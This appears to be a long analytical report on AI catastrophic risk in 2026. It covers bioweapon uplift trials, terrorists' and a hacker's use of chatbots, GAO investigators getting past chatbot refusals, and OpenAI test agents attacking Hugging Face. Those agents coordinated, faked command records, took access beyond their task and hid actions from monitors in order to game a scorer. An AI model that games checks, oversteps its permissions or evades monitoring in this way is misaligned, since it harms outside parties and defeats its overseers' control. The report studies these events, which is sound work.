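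This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, because a threshold serves a different purpose from an experiment. If a developer wrongly decides that a model has reached the threshold, some biologists get unnecessary refusals, whereas the opposite mistake could help someone carry out an attack. Developers therefore have reason to apply safeguards long before anyone has proved that they are needed, and saying that a model has reached the threshold is a much weaker claim than saying that a novice could now make a weapon with it. Anthropic has made a stronger claim about another of its models, Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the company said its own tests found that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", including capabilities the person couldn't find elsewhere. But Fable 5 is about a year newer than most of the models in the trial,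 which may explain the difference.

Developers can also change the thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give such groups significant uplift, but don't meet the new definition. They might well have met the old one. The new wording is arguably clearer, since almost any good research tool helps significantly. But if a company rewrites a limit as its products approach it, outsiders have little reason to be reassured that the products stay below it.

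Outsiders also have trouble checking these judgements. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. An independent review by MCNAIR noted that this decision depended heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. The newest automated test for the threshold that the reviewers knew of had appeared months earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8.

### What nobody has measured

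The trial took place in a fully equipped laboratory that already had the materials. A real attacker would have to find a place to work and obtain the materials, perhaps from suppliers that screen orders for DNA. The participants practised separate tasks without having to combine them into one project, and the virus they made was simpler than influenza. They didn't have to produce a dangerous agent in quantity or work out how to spread it. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path, and says the whole path is very hard to test.

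The trial also can't show how someone who wants to hurt people would behave, because its participants were ordinary volunteers. They were paid by the hour, had no reason to hide, and stopped after eight weeks. A terrorist would have to avoid the police but might keep trying for years. He might also care much more about succeeding, or he might give up after a month of failed cell cultures.

The study also did not include skilled people, who may matter more. Someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience already has much of what the beginners lacked, and could more easily notice when a model was wrong. The same gain from AI might therefore take them further. METR's researcher thinks studies of expert teams are essential, but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define for research nobody has done before.

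He suggests that an increase of 15 percentage points in a future trial would be a significant finding. A trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting that. If 6.6% of people succeeded without AI and 21.6% with it, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 80 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of a clear result. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take more than 300 per group.

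A lack of money needn't prevent either. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and METR's researcher says that finding staff was the harder part. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

If a trial with 2026 models found a 15-point gain, sceptics could no longer say that a lack of skill would stop most beginners, though they could still argue that the other steps would stop them and that few people want to try. If beginners had plenty of practice with those models and again did no better than the control group, people who fear lone attackers would have to stop treating the models' test scores as a warning about beginners. A large gain among trained biologists would strengthen the case for fearing lone attackers, but far fewer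 people have that training, so the danger would come from a smaller group than the one Amodei describes.

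## What terrorist groups and criminals have done with AI

People who want to hurt others are harder to study than the volunteers in the laboratory trial. The best evidence about how they use AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who has spent almost a decade studying Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria whose insurgency has killed tens of thousands of people. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she writes that former members told her in summer 2025 and early 2026 that they had begun using AI years earlier.

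### Boko Haram's AI units

Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the movement's two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group known as JAS, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all ordinary commercial tools. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* dates the first use to 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

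Former members described asking AI how to identify and repair captured weapons, make bombs more powerful, plan raids and avoid detection. After a failed attack, they asked it what had gone wrong. One told Juelich that the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on a raid, and had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

Foreign instructors linked to the Islamic State visited ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025. They brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to word requests to AI tools and get around refusals. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. JAS had its own foreign contacts. Each faction then set up a specialist unit that managed the accounts and paid for the subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they sent their questions to the unit. A former JAS commander described a unit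 of 23 people working at a solar-powered site, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek account of Al Jazeera's reporting.

Boko Haram differs from the lone attacker with a chatbot whom Amodei fears, because it already had bomb-makers, weapons specialists and years of combat experience. It used AI much as a company would, to help skilled staff. The laboratory trial tested beginners, so its disappointing result is weak evidence about experienced people.

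AI gave ISWAP's fighters good advice, but carrying it out was still hard. When the army dug trenches around its bases to stop motorcycle attacks, the group used AI to copy a jumping technique from a film. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The fighters kept going after the first death, when most participants in a university trial would have quit.

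#### How far the accounts can be checked

Former members of a terrorist group may exaggerate, misremember or tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. They may also credit AI with things they learned from the instructors who brought it. If bombs became more powerful after foreign experts arrived with laptops, some of the improvement may have come from what the experts taught.

There are some reasons to believe them. Juelich already knew the movement well when she began asking about AI, and people from two mutually hostile factions gave her similar accounts. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists online, also infiltrated a forum of Islamic State supporters and found them exchanging advice on using AI and evading its safeguards. That supports the claim that this knowledge circulates among jihadists, though it can't confirm what happened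 in a camp in Nigeria. The AI companies' records of the conversations would be a better check, if the companies could identify the accounts.

Another difficulty is that some of the interviewees, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Their own experience was therefore with much weaker models than those of late 2026.

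Juelich doesn't claim to have measured how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, nor does she claim that it enabled any attack the group couldn't have carried out before. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that her findings fit his own research, which suggests that AI is mostly a "force multiplier" and less likely to produce new kinds of attack. That is close to what Byman and Subrahmanian expected. The sceptics were less accurate about how quickly terrorists would adopt AI, since Boko Haram started using it within months of ChatGPT's release, even though it had to run its computers on solar power.

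Some former members also said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Their accounts weaken the argument that terrorists with territory and supporters would have no interest in such weapons, though the group's use of AI has remained conventional.

### What four chatbots gave American investigators

The former fighters said they could usually get past a chatbot's refusals. In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to do the same. They obtained attack plans that GAO called "viable" in the subtitle of its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November.

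GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they randomly assigned two of the chatbots to help plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got around the refusals and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

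Experts then confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The plans also contained mistakes. One proposed attacking an event on a day when it wasn't taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports. A careful attacker would notice such errors when visiting the site, but the visit would give the police another chance to detect him.

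The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't always make clear which parts came from ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots had helped. GAO agreed such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also accepted that four tests were too few for statistical significance or for ranking the chatbots.

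Anthropic's objection is good. People planned bombings long before chatbots existed, and a determined investigator with a search engine might have produced something similar in a week. But GAO showed that the safeguards failed against people who kept trying. One company told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and the rest got a safer alternative. An attacker can tolerate hundreds of unhelpful replies if a few others contain what he needs.

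All four companies say they have improved their products since. OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this. One company suspended an investigator's account, though only after the testing had ended. That would be too late to keep the information from a real attacker, but the company might still have time to alert the police.

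#### A comparison with web search

Tech Against Terrorism has tried to make the comparison that GAO lacked. For its benchmark, the group asked 27 models for help with terrorism and graded 2,339 answers, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The models refused outright 57% of the time, but about a third of the answers gave "meaningful uplift" beyond what an ordinary web search would easily find.

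That average covers very different models. Two open-weight models that someone had stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the figure for a well-guarded commercial chatbot would presumably be lower than the average. Compliance also depended on wording, rising from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same technical question as research. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, regards the results as a lower bound, because the testers asked simple, single questions and didn't persist as GAO's investigators had. But the benchmark measures only the text that models produce, and the laboratory trial showed that a model can give good answers without the person using it succeeding at the task.

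### A data theft and a rocket

Criminals have less need than terrorists to turn written instructions into physical skill, because much of what they want is on computers. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to attack several Mexican government agencies for about a month from December 2025. The hacker asked it in Spanish to find weaknesses in the agencies' networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. Claude objected at first but then complied.

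Gambit says the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records can't each belong to a different person. Some of the agencies said they found no sign of a breach. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. If Gambit is right, one person with a commercial chatbot may have done what would once have taken a skilled team. But the harm was theft, which a country can recover from, and there are no known deaths.

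In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, an extract from her essay published by Homeland Security Newswire, Juelich writes that the Houthis in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket. The Houthis are a large group that controls Yemen's capital, and they already had missiles, many from Iran. By her account, AI took the place of a software engineer in a weapons programme that already existed, much as it helped Boko Haram's existing bomb-makers.

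### How often attackers try and how often they succeed

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Juelich forecast from this record by imagining that a major cyber, chemical or biological attack has already happened. They look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed to it, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. A pre-mortem is useful for finding weak points, but it can't show how likely an attack is, because it assumes one. This one also isn't independent support for the Boko Haram research, since Juelich worked on both.

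The other approach is to break the expected harm into parts. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang use a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people attempt an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that work, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. AI could change any of the three. For example, more people may attempt an attack if a chatbot makes it look feasible, and more of them may succeed if it finds the flaw in their plan.

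Kempkey and her colleagues consider three ways smaller wars and AI might worsen catastrophic terrorism, and judge how likely each is to increase each part of the formula. They use the British government's scale for intelligence assessments, on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "a realistic possibility" means 40–50%.

| Source of help for terrorists | More attempts? | More successes? | Greater severity? |
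|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spreading from war zones | Unlikely | Likely soon, highly likely as AI advances | Realistic possibility |
| AI help with planning attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

Each percentage is the chance of any increase, even a trivial one, so a 70% chance that the success rate will rise doesn't mean a large rise is likely. Kempkey and her colleagues also assume that terrorists get access to sufficiently capable AI, and they don't try to predict when that will happen. They are least confident about coordination, for which they found no historical precedent.

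The paper's example of skills spreading is Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, though the attacks had increased before those reports. The paper concludes that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. Juelich's interviews suggest that this is out of date, because the instructors who came to Nigeria were teaching people to use AI.

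Her accounts also show how the parts of the formula can affect one another. Better planning should make a raid more likely to succeed. If 20 fighters can do the work of 200, the group can also carry out more raids, and it loses fewer experienced men each time.

#### Why severity matters most for a global catastrophe

Suppose that terrorists attempt 100 attacks a year, that 20% succeed and that each success kills 10 people. (These figures are invented.) The expected toll is

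100 × 0.2 × 10 = 200 deaths a year

If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, from 100 to 150 attempts and from 20% to 30%, the death toll more than doubles, from 200 to 450 (150 × 0.3 × 10), even though each successful attack still kills 10 people.

Even if all 150 attempts succeeded, 1,500 people would die, so a global catastrophe would require far deadlier attacks. For the 150 attacks to kill a million people, each would have to kill about 6,700, more than twice as many as died on 11 September 2001.

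None of the known cases comes near destroying the world. Boko Haram made its bombs more powerful, GAO's investigators planned bombings and damage to the grid, and the hacker in Mexico stole files. Juelich writes that the cases she describes have not reached the catastrophic threshold that the heads of AI companies warn about. But Boko Haram was already carrying out attacks that killed dozens of people, so if the former members of the group are right, AI has probably contributed to some mass-casualty attacks. Small gains could also add up to new abilities. Former members told Juelich that AI played an important part in teaching them to turn drones into weapons.

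### Why four quiet years prove little

Terrorists have had AI since 2023 without causing a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that they won't, because four years is a short time in which to observe a rare event. If the chance of an AI-assisted global catastrophe had been 10% a year, which would be very high, there would still have been about a 66% chance of getting through four years without one (0.9⁴). With a 1% yearly chance, it would have been about 96%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the 1% estimate over the 10% estimate by only about 1.5 to 1.

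Even that treats the four years as alike, but the models improved throughout, and the early years are little evidence of what terrorists would do with a much stronger model.

Outsiders also learn about terrorists' use of AI late. Modern Ghana reports that until recently, experts thought such groups used it largely for propaganda and recruitment, but according to Juelich, Boko Haram had been using it in its operations since 2023. Her evidence came from former members who were willing to talk. A small cult working on a biological weapon might have no such people, so outsiders might not learn about the weapon until the cult used it.

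The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming view of the models available so far. If chatbots had already removed the main obstacles to mass killing, one might expect Boko Haram, which is well funded and has experienced weapons specialists, foreign instructors and some interest in weapons that could kill on that scale, to have got further than better bombs and smaller raids. But the group may never have tried, in which case the lack of such an attack is evidence about its motives rather than about what AI could have helped it do.

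## What developers' own systems did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company's computers although nobody had told them to, and OpenAI discovered the attack only after it was over. By contrast, in the known cases of terrorists and criminals using AI, somebody wanted to do harm and used an AI tool to help.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were copies of OpenAI's models, each connected to a virtual computer that let it run programs. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. In each task, the agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. It intended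 the agents to work alone, without internet access.

Two researchers from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

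The agents that caused the trouble were mostly stuck on their tasks. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test's designers had unintentionally made some of these tasks impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked on a task.

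#### What the agents were trying to do

Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could read the agents' stated reasons. Those reasons may not fully explain what the agents did, and they don't imply that the agents had feelings about it.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper describing the test, and took it to mean that an automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI still lists looking up solutions among the main causes. METR's explanation fits the records better, because many of the agents already had their answers.

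OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", then noted that it still had a goal to reach. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. In their reasoning, they mentioned that the research into cheating would be widely useful, and many showed a general tendency to help their "peers".

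This is some of the best evidence so far for one part of the loss-of-control argument, the claim that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to acquire access and resources. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and other means of access that might help the group. It also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Training had apparently made this sort of behaviour more likely, though nobody had trained the model to attack Hugging Face.

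#### How well they worked together

While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents that had little time left and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest of the group. METR thinks the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

The group was also disorganised. Agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

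METR also looked for attempts by agents to hide what they were doing. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined contained faked results, in which an agent seemed to run one command but ran another. All the fakes METR noticed were small, obvious trials, though it may have missed more convincing ones. When the agents reasoned about faking their records, they focused on fooling the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

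These findings have limits. Three people could not read all the material, so METR relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, and it describes those models as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The agreement also did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for judging the risk of a global catastrophe.

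#### How the attack ended

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests. The hacker who reportedly used Claude against Mexican government agencies took far more sensitive information.

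Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Many of their runs had already stopped the day before, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Others then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July had full control of a cluster of its research computers. OpenAI investigated after a security alert that day, and on 20 July connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and an OpenAI team saw some of the messages at the time. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the people on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the system they were using. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

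### Other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured security tests going back to April. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (KPBS, 2026) reports that Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, so the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models.

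California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The databases appear to be those of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, since IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the alleged targets. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

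It's hard to tell how common such incidents are, because the published figures measure different things. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had made 27 of those cases public. A "loss of control", as California uses the term, can be as minor as an agent reaching a website during a test, and California doesn't claim in its lawsuit that there were 80 successful attacks. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns about this loose use of the term. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

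### What the companies paused

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research that let them run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which research could restart. In August it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks) on models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that this pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run was still on hold.

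| When (2026) | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's research use of its most advanced models with code or internet access | Some work soon restarted under new controls |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Restarted after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause |
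| By 31 August | Anthropic's outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | Restarted on 1 October |

The September pause came after another escape. On 20 September a research model at OpenAI got limited access to the internet during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had tightened its security by then and detected the problem within minutes, much faster than before. But California alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically, and that it continued for two more hours until people stepped in.

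OpenAI resumed training after an 11-day pause, during which it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it fixed what the agents found. OpenAI also said it hadn't found a way for agents to "trivially" reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could with more effort. On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a separate review from earlier in the year, which found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the faults affecting its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had checked the repairs.

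These pauses show that a developer can stop its most valuable work and survive, but also how much depends on the developer's own judgement. OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop whenever it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, but OpenAI decides when its safeguards are insufficient, and in July it resumed tests that it wrongly thought were safe.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, that may give outsiders a better view of its systems. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees, which is more than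 this arrangement gives them.

### How capable the newest models are

In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities require which safeguards. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without a person's help.

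As with biological weapons, a developer may classify a model cautiously before it has firm evidence, but here there is already some evidence from outside the laboratory. The July agents found previously unknown flaws in software that real companies were using. OpenAI described the agents' main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than Astra.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust.

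Those percentages depend on both how often a model attempts such an attack and how often it succeeds. Astra may therefore be more likely than its predecessor to exceed its instructions, or just better at completing the attacks it attempts. Either would make an accident inside a company more serious, but only a greater tendency to exceed instructions would suggest that its training had gone more wrong.

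#### How much AI research AI now does

Arguments that a developer will lose control of a superintelligence usually depend on AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

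These two results are compatible, as Amdahl's law shows. If AI did 26% of the work in no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. The calculation treats Anthropic's percentage as a share of time, which it may not be, and leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74%. Still, it shows why a rapid rise in how much research AI does could speed up the work only modestly at first, and much more later.

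Anthropic made these measurements itself and used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so they are weak evidence of exactly how much Claude does. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain by generous ratings alone. The measurements suggest that AI is doing more of the research but hasn't yet set off the explosion that Stix and colleagues describe.

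### Whether to blame the tests or the models

California blames OpenAI's management. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. On this view, talk of rogue AI distracts from ordinary corporate carelessness. The missed warnings and missing safeguards support this view. OpenAI itself says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

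OpenAI accepts that its security failed and calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning and might be the last one people get.

Both sides have an interest in their own explanation. California has to show that OpenAI behaved badly, while OpenAI's spokesman answered the lawsuit by saying that every developer has the same problem, which would make OpenAI look less negligent. But both explanations can be true. Bad security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner, and METR's findings explain why they then attacked someone.

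A defender of the first explanation could reply that the test gave the agents a motive. Most of them had tasks that their model had never solved, and they may have taken more risks because they could tell it was a test. A little evidence supports this. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language account of an article that OpenAI published in December, describes a study in which models that reason a lot about how they will be graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Anthropic saw the opposite in the altered model that Amodei described, which behaved worse when it treated a situation as real.

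But the behaviour had begun outside security tests. In May one agent tried to get around its restrictions while filling in a spreadsheet, because the task linked to documents it couldn't open. Another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Ordinary work often involves missing files and impossible requests, so better-designed security tests wouldn't remove the problem.

The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that developers can lose control of their own systems, at least for a while. Hundreds of agents did something their developer hadn't asked for, and the developer, one of the world's leading AI companies, took days to find out. A terrorist group couldn't have caused the same accident with a model of its own, because only a few companies could train one that good.

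They don't show that anyone has built a system people can't stop. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI could end their runs because the agents depended on its computers. The agents also recorded what they were doing in words investigators could read. An AI that hid its reasoning, or copied itself to machines its developer didn't control, would be much harder to stop. The loss-of-control argument also requires a system that can overpower everyone else. These agents were far from that, since they couldn't fool an automatic scorer.

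The attack is also relevant to the risk from terrorists and criminals. OpenAI warns that attackers may start deliberately using groups of cooperating agents, and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

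## How fast dangerous capability spreads

How quickly training gets cheaper partly determines how soon other models match the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and who ends up with them. Training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such falls in cost. More people can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance from their existing budget (the performance effect).

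Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and at first none of them can train a model with some dangerous ability. As training becomes more efficient, the developer becomes able to do it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the developer has moved on to a much stronger model. Large developers therefore tend to encounter each new danger before others do.

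A specialised biological tool like AlphaFold could be dangerous without being expensive to train, so its first owner needn't be a large developer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took in the same period.

The access effect matters most for attackers who only need a model that is good enough for their task. A terrorist who wants help growing a known virus can use such a model even if OpenAI has a better one. Last year's model may not be enough for someone who wants to seize power, because other people may have better ones.

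### How long a billion-dollar model stays expensive

Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and better methods divide the compute it needs by *g* every year. After *t* years, an equally good model costs

$1 billion ÷ *g*ᵗ

The cost reaches $1 million when *g*ᵗ = 1,000, so *t* = ln 1,000 ÷ ln *g*.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range of published estimates of *g* as 3 to 60. The lowest comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ho's team compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, as described in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated about six.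 In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got 16 or 60, depending on how he averaged his results.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until $100 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
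| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The $100 million column matters because some groups have that much money. On the slowest estimate, a cult as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could afford the training run in about two years.

The formula covers only the compute for one successful run, and it holds the price of chips constant. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combining that with a threefold yearly gain would cut the time until the model costs $1 million to train from 6.3 years to 4.8. Paying for staff, data and failed runs would lengthen the wait, and a cult can't easily hire the few people who know how to train such a model.

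Later dangerous abilities will also take longer to spread if the first models to have them cost more to train. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023. If the next dangerous ability first appears in a $10 billion model, and the cost of reproducing it falls to a third each year, that cost will take 8.4 years to reach $1 million, compared with 6.3 years for a $1 billion model.

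#### Why the estimates differ so much

Ho's 2024 study covered only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now get much of their models' improvement from later stages, such as training models to reason through a problem before answering. An estimate that includes those gains should be higher.

Scher also measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress by the leaders, because followers can train on answers from a stronger model, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Catch-up progress is the right thing to measure if the concern is the spread of AI, but distillation works only after somebody has built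 the stronger model.

But his method is fragile, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise about 240 million times (5¹²) in a year, which is implausible. More likely, xAI had used far more compute than it needed.

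One of Scher's ability levels implied a yearly gain of about 30,000 times, which helps explain why his weighted average is so much higher than his median. A critic blamed two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. When Scher removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.
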